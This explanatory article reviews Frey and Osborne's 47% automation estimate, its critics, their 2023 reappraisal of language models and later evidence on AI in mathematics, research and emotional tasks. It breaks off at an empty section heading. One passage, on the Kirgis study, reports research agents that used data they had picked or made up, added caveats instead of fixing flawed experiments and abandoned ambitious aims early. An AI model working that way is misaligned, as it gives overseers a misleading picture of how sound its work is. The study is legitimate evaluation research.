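# Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal of their 47% automation estimate

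## How did the 2013 study arrive at 47%, and why did others get 9% or 14%?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne (Michael Osborne on the title page), both of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. By this they meant the automation of jobs by computer-controlled equipment, including robots. The estimate is one of the best-known numbers in the debate about automation, and it rested on three limits on automation. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, they asked whether large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, had removed those limits.

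In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified work tasks as manual or cognitive and as routine or non-routine. Computers replaced people in routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down. Driving through city traffic counted as non-routine and therefore safe from automation. A year later Levy and Murnane wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that they could hardly imagine anyone finding the rules for it. But in October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

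Frey and Osborne concluded that the old line no longer held. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data, so nobody has to write the rules. Given enough data, they argued, engineers could already automate almost any task, routine or not, outside a few "engineering bottlenecks". They wrote the idea down as a production function:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Q is output, C is computer capital, L_S is labour on tasks that machines can do, L_NS is labour on tasks that they cannot, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of L_NS. Because C and L_S are added together, computers are perfect substitutes for workers on the tasks that machines can do. As computing gets cheaper, workers move to the other tasks. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks are counted in L_NS.

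### The three bottlenecks

Perception and manipulation means sensing cluttered surroundings and handling irregular objects. Robots in 2013 could recognise simple shapes, but a home is full of irregular objects in unpredictable places, and a robot that drops one has to detect the mistake and recover. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by adapting the surroundings. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could always determine their exact position. Frey and Osborne did not expect engineers to solve the problem fully within a decade or two.

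Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Frey and Osborne defined creative intelligence as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. They considered novelty alone easy, since programs already made drawings and composed music in the style of known composers. Value was the obstacle, because nobody could state what people find good clearly enough to put it into a program, and people disagree about what is good.

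Social intelligence covers negotiating, persuading, reading people and caring for them. Machines failed at this even in typed conversation. Programs had so far failed to pass for human in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time. Frey and Osborne attributed these failures to common-sense knowledge that people have but find hard to put into words.

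Frey and Osborne measured the bottlenecks using nine variables from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation.

| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Precise finger movements with very small objects |
| | Manual dexterity | Quick hand and arm movements to grasp, move or assemble objects |
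| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | How often the job requires them |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Unusual or clever ideas, creative ways to solve a problem |
| | Fine arts | Knowledge needed to produce music, dance, visual art, drama or sculpture |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Awareness of others' reactions and the reasons for them |
| | Negotiation | Bringing people together and reconciling differences |
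| | Persuasion | Changing people's minds or behaviour |
| | Assisting and caring for others | Personal, medical or emotional support |

Eight of the nine variables use O*NET's "level" rating, which comes with examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates quickly is medium, and open-heart surgery is high. Some of the variables only loosely match the abilities they are meant to capture. None of the three in the first group measures perception itself, and knowledge of the fine arts doesn't show how inventive an engineer is.

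### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

The 2010 edition of O*NET describes 903 occupations. Frey and Osborne merged them to match the government's employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97% of US employment.

No record existed of which of these jobs the new technology would take over, so Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. They did this with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department and reading the O*NET task lists. They asked whether, given big data, someone could specify a job's tasks well enough for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. The group gave an occupation a 1 only if all its tasks seemed automatable, allowing for some simplification of the work, and labelled only the occupations it felt most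 confident about. The paper's appendix lists 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and paralegals, and 33 labelled 0, including surgeons, clergy, lawyers and plumbers.

A Gaussian process classifier then extended the 70 labels to all 702 occupations. Think of each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each variable. The classifier assumes that every point has a hidden score f, a degree of automatability, and that f varies smoothly, so that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. Of all the smooth functions that could describe f, it gives most weight to those that agree with the labels. Far from any labelled occupation the score drifts back to 0, which amounts to having no opinion. A logistic formula turns the score into a probability:

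P(computerisable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2.75 gives 0.94 and a score of −0.49 gives 0.38. Ordinary logistic regression uses the same formula, but its f is a weighted sum of the nine variables. The Gaussian process also lets the variables interact, so dexterity, for example, might matter only in jobs that need little originality.

To test the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Their main measure was the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 ranks above a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 and the linear model 0.827. The Gaussian process's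 good score shows that the labellers' opinions followed a pattern in O*NET that the classifier could reproduce, but the test did not compare those opinions with what happened to actual jobs.

Frey and Osborne treated their labels (1 for automatable, 0 for not) as noisy measurements, so an occupation's final probability could contradict its label. In six of the 70 cases, the probability fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label. Surveyors and judicial law clerks were labelled 1 but scored 0.38 and 0.41. Transportation managers, maids, hunters and trappers, and waiters were labelled 0 but scored between 0.59 and 0.94, with waiters the highest.

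In *Automation and the future of work*, a reply to critics, Osborne and Frey (2018) presented waiters as a case where the algorithm had corrected the experts. They wrote that it "was proven right" when the waiterless restaurant chain Eatsa opened. Eatsa's customers ordered on tablets and fetched their food from a wall of cubbyholes, so they did part of the waiter's job themselves. The chain closed its last restaurants in 2019 and became a software company. Restaurants fail for many reasons, so the closure does not prove that the experts' original label was right, but the opening of one small chain was weak evidence for a probability of 0.94 across a whole occupation.

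Frey and Osborne argued that labelling only the occupations they were confident about reduced the risk of subjective bias. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, an article from a US policy institute, disputes this, arguing that the method selects for agreement and that a pooled judgement is accurate only if the people in the pool do not all err in the same way. The objection seems right. Bus drivers, taxi drivers, delivery drivers and forklift operators were all labelled 1 at a time when driverless cars looked imminent. If the whole group was too optimistic about vehicles, all of those labels were wrong, and the classifier would have scored better on the half-and-half test by repeating the mistake. The confident cases are also the easy ones, so the AUC probably overstates how well the classifier performs on the remaining 632 occupations.

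### What the 47% counts

In the last step, Frey and Osborne divided occupations into three groups by their probability of automation, with cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7, and added up the 2010 employment in each group. High-risk occupations, those with a probability of at least 0.7, accounted for 47% of US jobs, medium-risk occupations for 19%, and low-risk occupations for 33%.

This method counts either everyone in an occupation or no one, so the 47% is the share of workers in occupations above the 0.7 threshold, not the expected share of jobs lost. Imagine an economy with three occupations of 100 workers each, at probabilities of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.69. The threshold puts 200 of the 300 workers, or 67%, at high risk. Weighting each worker by the probability gives (95 + 71 + 69) / 300, or 78%. If the probabilities were 0.71, 0.71 and 0.05, the threshold would still give 67%, but the weighted figure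 would drop to 49%. In the actual study, some large occupations are close to the threshold. Delivery drivers and maids, at 0.69, are excluded from the 47%, while carpenters, at 0.72, are included. Even the weighted figure would not be a forecast of job losses, because the probabilities concern whether a machine could do the work, not whether anyone will buy the machine.

Most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production fell into the high-risk group. More surprisingly, so did many in services, sales and construction. Management, teaching, health care, engineering, science and the arts were mostly low-risk. Jobs in the same field could differ widely. The estimated probability of automation was 0.94 for paralegals and 0.035 for lawyers. Pay and education both fell as the probability rose, so Frey and Osborne expected computers to mainly replace low-paid jobs, after decades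 of replacing middle-income ones.

Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline with two waves of automation. The first wave would take the high-risk jobs. A plateau would follow while engineers made slow progress on perception and manipulation, which medium-risk work such as installation and repair requires. The second wave would reach the low-risk third of employment only once machines had creative and social intelligence. The averages of the nine variables explain this order. Originality averages 51 in low-risk occupations and 32 in high-risk ones, while the score for cramped work spaces is highest in the medium-risk group, at 37, compared with 19 in the low-risk group and 31 in the high-risk group. The order would not hold if machines could write and converse before they could handle cluttered spaces.

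Frey and Osborne acknowledged what they had left out. They estimated what was technically possible over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of capital, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether a firm automates, and they treated the jobs of 2010 as fixed. Because they assigned each probability to a whole occupation, the estimate also did not account for cases where a machine takes over some tasks and the worker spends the freed time on others.

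### The lower estimates

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) criticised that last gap in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, arguing that machines replace tasks, and that two people with the same job title often perform different ones. They wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and used its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks workers what they do at work.

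They first gave each American in the survey the 2013 probability for their occupation. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each person had several candidate probabilities. The economists used a regression to predict the probability from the share of working time people spent on tasks such as selling, presenting and using their hands, and from traits such as gender, education and income. They then gave more weight to the candidates closest to the prediction, ran the regression again, and repeated this until the weights settled. When they applied the final equation to every worker, 9% of Americans had a predicted probability of 0.7 or above. Across 21 countries, the share also averaged 9%, and it ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

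Their most concrete evidence concerns bookkeepers, whose jobs the 2013 study gave a 0.98 probability of automation, and retail salespeople, whose jobs it gave 0.92. Yet in another US survey, only 24% of bookkeepers and 4% of retail salespeople worked without group work or face-to-face contact. Both jobs therefore involve a lot of contact with people, but that may not make them hard to automate. Cashiers also work face to face, and Frey and Osborne had already noted that self-service checkouts replaced many of them.

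The gap between 47% and 9% may come more from the 0.7 cutoff than from disagreement about how automatable work is on average. The 2013 probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, while those of Arntz and colleagues cluster towards the middle, with a US mean of 38% and few above the cutoff. Real variation within occupations could produce this pattern, but so could a regression that fails to distinguish between occupations. Suppose that 100 workers have a probability of 0.95 and another 100 have 0.05, but the survey questions don't distinguish the two groups. The best estimate for every worker is then 0.5. The average stays the same, but the share above 0.7 falls from 50% to zero. Arntz and colleagues attribute the whole difference to variation in tasks, but they changed both the data and the statistical model, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

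In March 2018, OECD economists Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini published another estimate in *Automation, skills use and training*. Their paper uses the same survey but stays closer to the 2013 method, with the same bottlenecks and a finer classification of occupations. Quintini explains in a 2019 set of conference slides, also titled *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, that the finer codes come from the survey's Canadian sample, which has four-digit occupation codes where the Mannheim group had two-digit ones. Across 32 countries, 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7, which is more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32% of jobs lay between 0.5 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would raise the estimate from 14% to 46%.

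Osborne and Frey answered both studies that April. They objected to the Mannheim study's use of personal traits as inputs. In such a model, an accountant's job becomes safer as the salary rises, and a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is at less risk from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. Low pay and little schooling are common in exposed jobs, but they don't cause the exposure. The argument is sound, but it does less to defend 47%. A high salary may well indicate tasks that the survey misses, and the effect of gender in the Mannheim regression is tiny compared with that of education. The OECD study, which they praised for leaving out demographic variables, also still arrived at 14%.

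Frey and Osborne found it hard to believe that variation within occupations could explain the difference between 14% and 47%. They wrote that a taxi driver or a cashier does much the same work everywhere, and that the OECD had published no breakdown by occupation to support its explanation. Firms also rearrange work to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work on different soils, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors. This is a fair objection to both rival estimates, which take the present mix of tasks as fixed. But Frey and Osborne offered no measurement of their own, while the Mannheim figures on bookkeepers are at least a start.

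Frey and Osborne also argued that their model was more accurate. Both rival studies relied on the 2013 labels for automatability, so they reasoned that the better model was the one that better predicted held-out labels. By AUC, the 2013 classifier beat the OECD's linear model. This comparison helps show which model best extends the 2013 labellers' opinions, but it doesn't test whether those opinions were correct, and the 47%, 14% and 9% estimates all depend on the same 70 judgements. A later OECD paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, collected new judgements from AI specialists, who rated about 100 separate skills and abilities instead of whole jobs. It then used O*NET to work out which occupations depend on them.

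## What did the authors conclude in 2023 about language models?

Frey and Osborne concluded that language models had eased, but not removed, the three bottlenecks to automation they identified in 2013. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, had widened the range of tasks that machines could do. But "in the absence of major breakthroughs", they expected the bottlenecks to keep limiting automation for the foreseeable future.

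The Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, announced the working paper on 18 September 2023 with a summary by Frey (2023), *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*. Frey and Osborne (2023) then restated the argument for general readers in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, and Frey explained it in interviews. The *Brown Journal of World Affairs* posted the article, *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), on 27 February 2024, in volume 30, issue 1. The account below is based on these summaries and interviews.

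### What remained of each bottleneck

The social bottleneck shrank the most. In 2013 it covered social tasks in general, and the evidence for it included programs that couldn't pass for human even in typed conversation. By 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could give human-like written answers to a very wide range of questions. Frey and Osborne therefore stopped claiming that remote conversation was hard to automate and limited the bottleneck to work done in person. Frey's rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially automate it. They also considered transactional relationships more exposed to automation than long-standing ones.

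Frey and Osborne's argument for in-person work starts from the fact that "LLMs don't have bodies" (working paper, quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology*). A model can write to a client but can't meet one in person. Once everyone has a model to write for them, a good letter no longer sets its sender apart, so the meeting matters more. Frey and Osborne give the example of love letters, where a lot depends on the first date if AI writes everybody's. They expected people who can build relationships and persuade others face to face to do well in management, the professions and customer service.

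This argument is partly about what machines can do and partly about what people will value and pay for. On the second part, in Asia Economy's August 2023 *Interview with Professor Carl Benedict Frey of Oxford University*, Frey cited research that apparently found doctors better at persuading patients to accept life-saving treatment in person than remotely. But that research compares human doctors in two settings and doesn't show how patients respond to a machine. Physical presence also protects some jobs much better than others, and it did little to protect cashiers.

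Frey and Osborne concluded that in creative work, models would mostly recombine existing ideas. They argued that AI does well where it has plenty of data and a goal that can be stated, such as a high score in a video game or a close match to Shakespeare's language. A model can write a letter in Shakespeare's style because it can be trained on his works. Someone who wants to make something entirely new has no such examples and can't say in advance what the result should maximise. Frey told Meyer that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

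This reasoning resembles their 2013 point about defining value, but it implies that less work is safe from automation, because it excludes work in an established style. That is a large concession, since a lot of paid creative work consists of sequels in Frey's sense, such as another episode or another advertisement. The argument also has a gap, because a machine may be able to learn a goal that nobody can state. People can often recognise good work that they could not have specified, and developers can train a model on those reactions instead of on a definition. OpenAI had already trained its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Such ratings may well favour the familiar, so Frey and Osborne could still be right about breakthroughs.

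On perception and manipulation, Frey summarizes Osborne as arguing that people can't accept errors in the physical world as readily as they accept a clumsy sentence. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, make many errors, and nobody can explain their decisions. Osborne therefore expected firms to use them first where little is at stake, as in customer service, or where engineers can simplify the surroundings, as Kiva Systems did in Amazon's warehouses.

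The tasks considered safe from automation barely changed here, but the reason did. The 2013 study had stressed how hard it was to recognise and handle irregular objects. Under the 2023 argument, a robot could do both quite well and still be too unreliable to use around people. Frey's summary gives driving as an example of high-stakes work, though ten years earlier the experts had labelled several driving jobs automatable. The 2023 claim doesn't withdraw those labels, because it concerns generative AI "in its current form", but it is a much more cautious view of driving.

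### "Not yet an automation technology"

Frey and Osborne called generative AI "not yet an automation technology" because it needed a human in the loop, meaning a person who decides what to ask for, then selects, fact-checks, edits and approves the output. Checking is necessary because language models hallucinate, producing false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Frey and Osborne expected this to continue, so they thought firms would mostly keep a person in the loop and would hesitate to use the models where mistakes are serious or irreversible.

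This is in slight tension with Frey's rule about remote tasks. The two are compatible if the rule describes what AI might eventually do and "not yet" describes how firms could use it in 2023. Even then, keeping a human in the loop protects jobs less than it might seem. If one editor with a language model can produce as much as ten writers used to, a human is still in the loop, but the other nine writers lose that work.

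Frey and Osborne also declined to publish a new estimate to replace the 47%. Meyer, who interviewed Frey for *Fortune*, reports that they did so because they expected AI mainly to simplify in-person tasks, not take them over completely, and thought its drawbacks were unlikely to disappear soon. Frey added that the bottlenecks would not last indefinitely.

These are reasons to expect few job losses, but the 47% was an estimate of what was technically possible, and Frey and Osborne thought the scope of automation had grown. By the 2013 definition, a new estimate would probably have been higher. Rerunning the old model would not have been enough to produce one, because its four social variables don't record how much of the work happens in person, the distinction the 2023 argument depends on.

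### Easier entry and lower pay

Frey and Osborne expected less skilled workers to gain the most from generative AI. They reasoned that because models learn from huge samples of the internet, their output resembles the average of what is there, which helps a poor writer but not an excellent one. In the interview with Asia Economy, Frey made the same point about programmers who use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

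The premise that a language model produces the average of its training data is weaker than the conclusion that less skilled workers gain the most. A model doesn't have to produce that average, as Frey and Osborne's own example shows: a user who asks for Shakespeare gets an imitation of Shakespeare, not of a typical web page. Less skilled workers could still gain the most, because a person below the model's level has more to gain from its help than a person above it. But as models improve, fewer people will be above that level.

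When more people can do a job, more people compete for it. Frey and Osborne therefore thought that creative professionals were more likely to earn less than to lose their jobs to a machine. Frey acknowledged that this depends on demand. If cheaper content makes people want more of it, pay may not fall, but people have limited time to consume it.

If AI halves the time it takes to write an article, the effect on writers' total hours depends on demand. If clients buy twice as many articles, the hours stay the same. If clients buy only 30% more, the hours fall by 35%, and existing writers have to share the remaining work with newcomers.

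Frey thinks AI lowers the barriers to knowledge work much as Uber, the ride-hailing company, and satellite navigation lowered them for driving. In February 2023, seven months before the working paper, *Fortune* reported his argument that Uber had, if anything, increased the number of people who drive for a living, but had cut existing drivers' earnings by about 10% (Prakash, 2023). He was still using a version of the comparison in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026). Once drivers had satellite navigation, he argued, knowing the name of every street in New York was no longer a valuable skill, and anybody with a driving licence could enter the trade through an app.

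### What happened to taxi drivers

The 10% comes from Frey's own research. Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption*, studied the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. Uber reached these cities at different times, starting with San Francisco in May 2010, so the economists could compare changes in cities that had Uber with changes in cities that did not have it yet. This is called a difference-in-differences design. Their equation was essentially:

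y_it = α_i + θ_t + δ × Uber_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the logarithm of drivers' working hours or hourly earnings in city i and year t. The term α_i captures lasting differences between cities, θ_t captures changes that affect every city in the same year, and X_it contains city characteristics such as the share of graduates. Uber_it is 1 from the year Uber arrived and 0 before it. The coefficient δ measures the effect of Uber, provided nothing else changed at the same time in the cities it entered. ε_it is the unexplained remainder.

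The data came from the American Community Survey, a yearly sample of 1% of the US population. The table gives the estimates of δ with their standard errors in brackets. An estimate of 0.1 means a rise of roughly 10%. The estimates in the last column allow for a separate long-run trend in each city.

| Outcome | Estimate | Estimate with city trends |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, all drivers | +0.078 (0.070) | +0.092 (0.079) |
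| Hours worked, employed drivers | +0.043 (0.082) | +0.066 (0.095) |
| Hours worked, self-employed drivers | +0.352 (0.241) | +0.387 (0.325) |
| Hourly earnings, employed drivers | −0.100 (0.046) | −0.082 (0.057) |
| Hourly earnings, self-employed drivers | +0.099 (0.113) | +0.079 (0.135) |

Only the 10% fall in employed drivers' hourly earnings is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it stops being significant once the equation includes city trends. Berger and colleagues estimate that self-employed drivers' hours rose by almost 50%, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of nearly 180%. The survey also grouped taxi and Uber drivers in one occupation and missed many Uber drivers whose main job was something else.

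The earnings result looks firmer in *Drivers of disruption*, the version that Berger, Chen and Frey published in the *European Economic Review* in 2018. In cities with Uber, the earnings of incumbent taxi drivers fell by about 10% relative to cities without it. The result held up in placebo tests and when the economists used Google search data to measure Uber use in each city. They found no significant effect on how much incumbents worked. Frey's figure of 10% has reasonable support, but the study doesn't establish that Uber increased the number of drivers.

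*Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) later provided better evidence on that point, using tax records. Its results appear in *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. Each additional year that Uber operated in a city raised a person's likelihood of entering the taxi trade there by 65% relative to the average entry rate. Low-earning incumbents became more likely to leave, and few of the incumbents who left took other jobs.

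The effect on pay depended on local taxi regulation. Four years after Uber's arrival, high-earning incumbents in cities with unregulated taxi markets had lost $1,200 a year and low-earning ones $600. In more regulated cities, the high earners lost about a third as much and the low earners lost nothing. In New York City, where regulation is very strict, both groups seem to have earned slightly more.

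Easier entry doesn't lower pay everywhere. Licensing might protect lawyers from newcomers with a language model, as regulation seems to have protected some taxi drivers, but freelance writers have no such protection. The comparison with Uber also holds only if a human is still involved in the work. Uber changed who drove and what they earned, but every car still had a driver. If a model can do the whole job, a driverless taxi is the better comparison.

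### Why they expected no early breakthrough

In their opinion piece, Frey and Osborne explained why they thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come soon. Language models had probably already been trained on a considerable fraction of the internet, so developers had little training data left to add. Poor AI-written text would spread online and make the web a worse source of it. Many people expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to slow around 2025 because of physical limits. They also wrote that energy accounted for a large fraction of the $100 million it cost to train GPT-4, and they doubted that this approach could continue given climate change.

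The supply of data is limited, but in 2023 the limit was further away than Frey and Osborne suggested. In *Will we run out of data*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032 on current trends. Frey and Osborne's argument about cost is weaker. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, according to Prakash, a hundred times what GPT-4 cost to train.

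All these reasons concern making models larger and giving them more text, so they have little bearing on progress from other sources, such as new training methods. Frey and Osborne admitted that the timing of innovation is notoriously hard to predict. They also didn't define a "major breakthrough", which makes their forecast hard to test. If AI overcomes a bottleneck and a critic calls the forecast wrong, a defender can reply that a breakthrough must have happened.

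### A tax on data

Frey and Osborne wanted a breakthrough in AI that would let it learn from small, carefully chosen collections of expert work. To encourage this, they proposed a tax on data, which would make methods that need a lot of data more expensive and give developers a reason to look for alternatives. They drew an analogy with the early car industry. Electric and combustion cars competed on roughly equal terms around 1900, until huge oil discoveries favoured combustion. A tax on oil at that point might have given electric cars the advantage. They did not suggest a rate or specify which data the tax would cover.

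Frey later studied a similar mechanism using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that restricts how firms use personal data. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) analysed AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the EU introduced the law, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for data-saving AI and fewer for data-intensive AI. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift. But the law also appears to have reduced overall AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established companies.

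The study supports the idea that restricting data can redirect research, but it also shows costs that the opinion piece did not mention. A tax might be easier on small firms than the GDPR was, because it could rise with the amount of data a company uses, whereas compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies. In the 2026 World Economic Forum interview, Frey argued that Europe needed to reconsider rules like the GDPR because of their costs to smaller firms. Frey also still believed that the period of improving AI by adding data and computing power was ending, and that further progress would require new ideas.

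## Have the three bottlenecks held since 2023?

The creative bottleneck no longer holds in work where a computer can check the answer, but it has held much better elsewhere. There is less evidence on in-person and physical work, and most of it doesn't test the claims Frey and Osborne still made in 2023. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) say that technology has narrowed all three bottlenecks. But Frey and Osborne had already conceded part of this, so the evidence that matters most is evidence that tests their remaining claims.

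### Proofs and programs

Frey and Osborne expected language models mostly to recombine existing ideas. If a model solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for generations, that would be evidence against their view, because the model would have had no earlier solution to imitate. Mathematics is a good field in which to look for such a case. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation at only 0.047 for mathematicians and 0.042 for application developers.

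On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

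Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution was also written in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as one of Frey's "sequels", even if a mathematician worked on it too. Frey and Osborne had already offered a reply, which is that AI does well where someone can state the goal, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. But they had also assumed that people who want something entirely new can't say beforehand what it should achieve. In mathematics they can, since mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to show during the 167 years when nobody could produce one.

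Checkable goals also matter in training. In reinforcement learning from verified rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that this is a real process of variation and selection, and that it can produce new knowledge. If that is right, even blind recombination can find something new when a reliable test picks out what works, so recombination is a barrier only where there is no such test.

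Mathematicians also explain why a result is true. Two days after the release, the German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians' score of 0.047 covered the whole job, so a machine that proves theorems does not by itself refute it. But if they scored low because their work requires originality, that reason now looks weak.

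Programmers are in a similar position. Broady and colleagues report that Spotify has announced that most of its developers no longer need to write code and instead review what AI writes. They also cite Anthropic's estimate, based on its own usage data, that nearly 75% of programming tasks are automatable. AI's performance is still uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports on OpenAI's tests of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI found that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

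### Research that is slow to check

If Frey and Osborne's reply is right, AI should do much worse at research with no quick test of success, and so far it does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each paper the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agent's versions as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

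The grades were higher for originality (3 and 2 out of 4) than for quality (2 and 1). The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In terms of the 2013 definition of creativity, they could produce something new but were poor judges of what would make it valuable.

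Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Welleck worked with scientists at US national laboratories, who supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields from plasma physics to materials science, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

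The distinction between checkable and open-ended work does not explain everything, though. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with a numerical goal, run by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and Epoch compared their gains with those of a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no improvement. Newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper describing it in training.

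A stated goal was therefore not enough. Lean can reject a bad step in a proof quickly and with certainty, but an experiment in training a model takes hours, costs money and gives noisy results. How quickly and reliably a result can be checked may matter as much as whether anyone can state the goal. That would make the boundary less secure for Frey and Osborne, because cheaper experiments or better simulations could move it without any advance in creativity.

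There is some evidence that the creativity bottleneck has weakened. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system whose paper passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and anyone who can generate papers easily can submit several and report only the one that gets in. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and carried them through to finished papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

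In the arts, the results mostly concern work in familiar forms. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes by people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that a video Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt showed creativity and judgement at the level of a human expert. Frey and Osborne had already accepted that models could imitate a style, so a model creating a new style that human artists took up would be much stronger evidence against their view.

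### Emotional intelligence without a body

By 2023 Frey and Osborne no longer argued that typed conversation was hard to automate, only that in-person work was. A fair test of that claim would compare a machine with a person who is physically present, for example in persuading patients to accept a treatment. Most studies of how models handle emotion don't make this comparison.

In 2025 Schlegel and colleagues gave several language models tests of emotional intelligence. The models scored 82% and people averaged about 56%, according to Broady and colleagues. The models also wrote new scenarios that worked as valid test questions, a task that had previously required human experts. Broady and colleagues conclude that AI can detect empathy and reason about it. The scores support only the narrower claim that models can identify the answers such tests count as correct. An upset patient might still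 not respond well to a model. Broady and colleagues also cite a study in which people answering medical questions offered more hope and reassurance than ChatGPT, whose answers were more neutral.

These results are bad for the 2013 version of the social bottleneck, but no test of written answers could count against the 2023 version.

In-person jobs could still be automated. A machine doesn't have to match a receptionist's manner if visitors are happy to check in on their phones. The more useful test is therefore whether people choose a person over a cheaper machine.

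### Robots and high-stakes work

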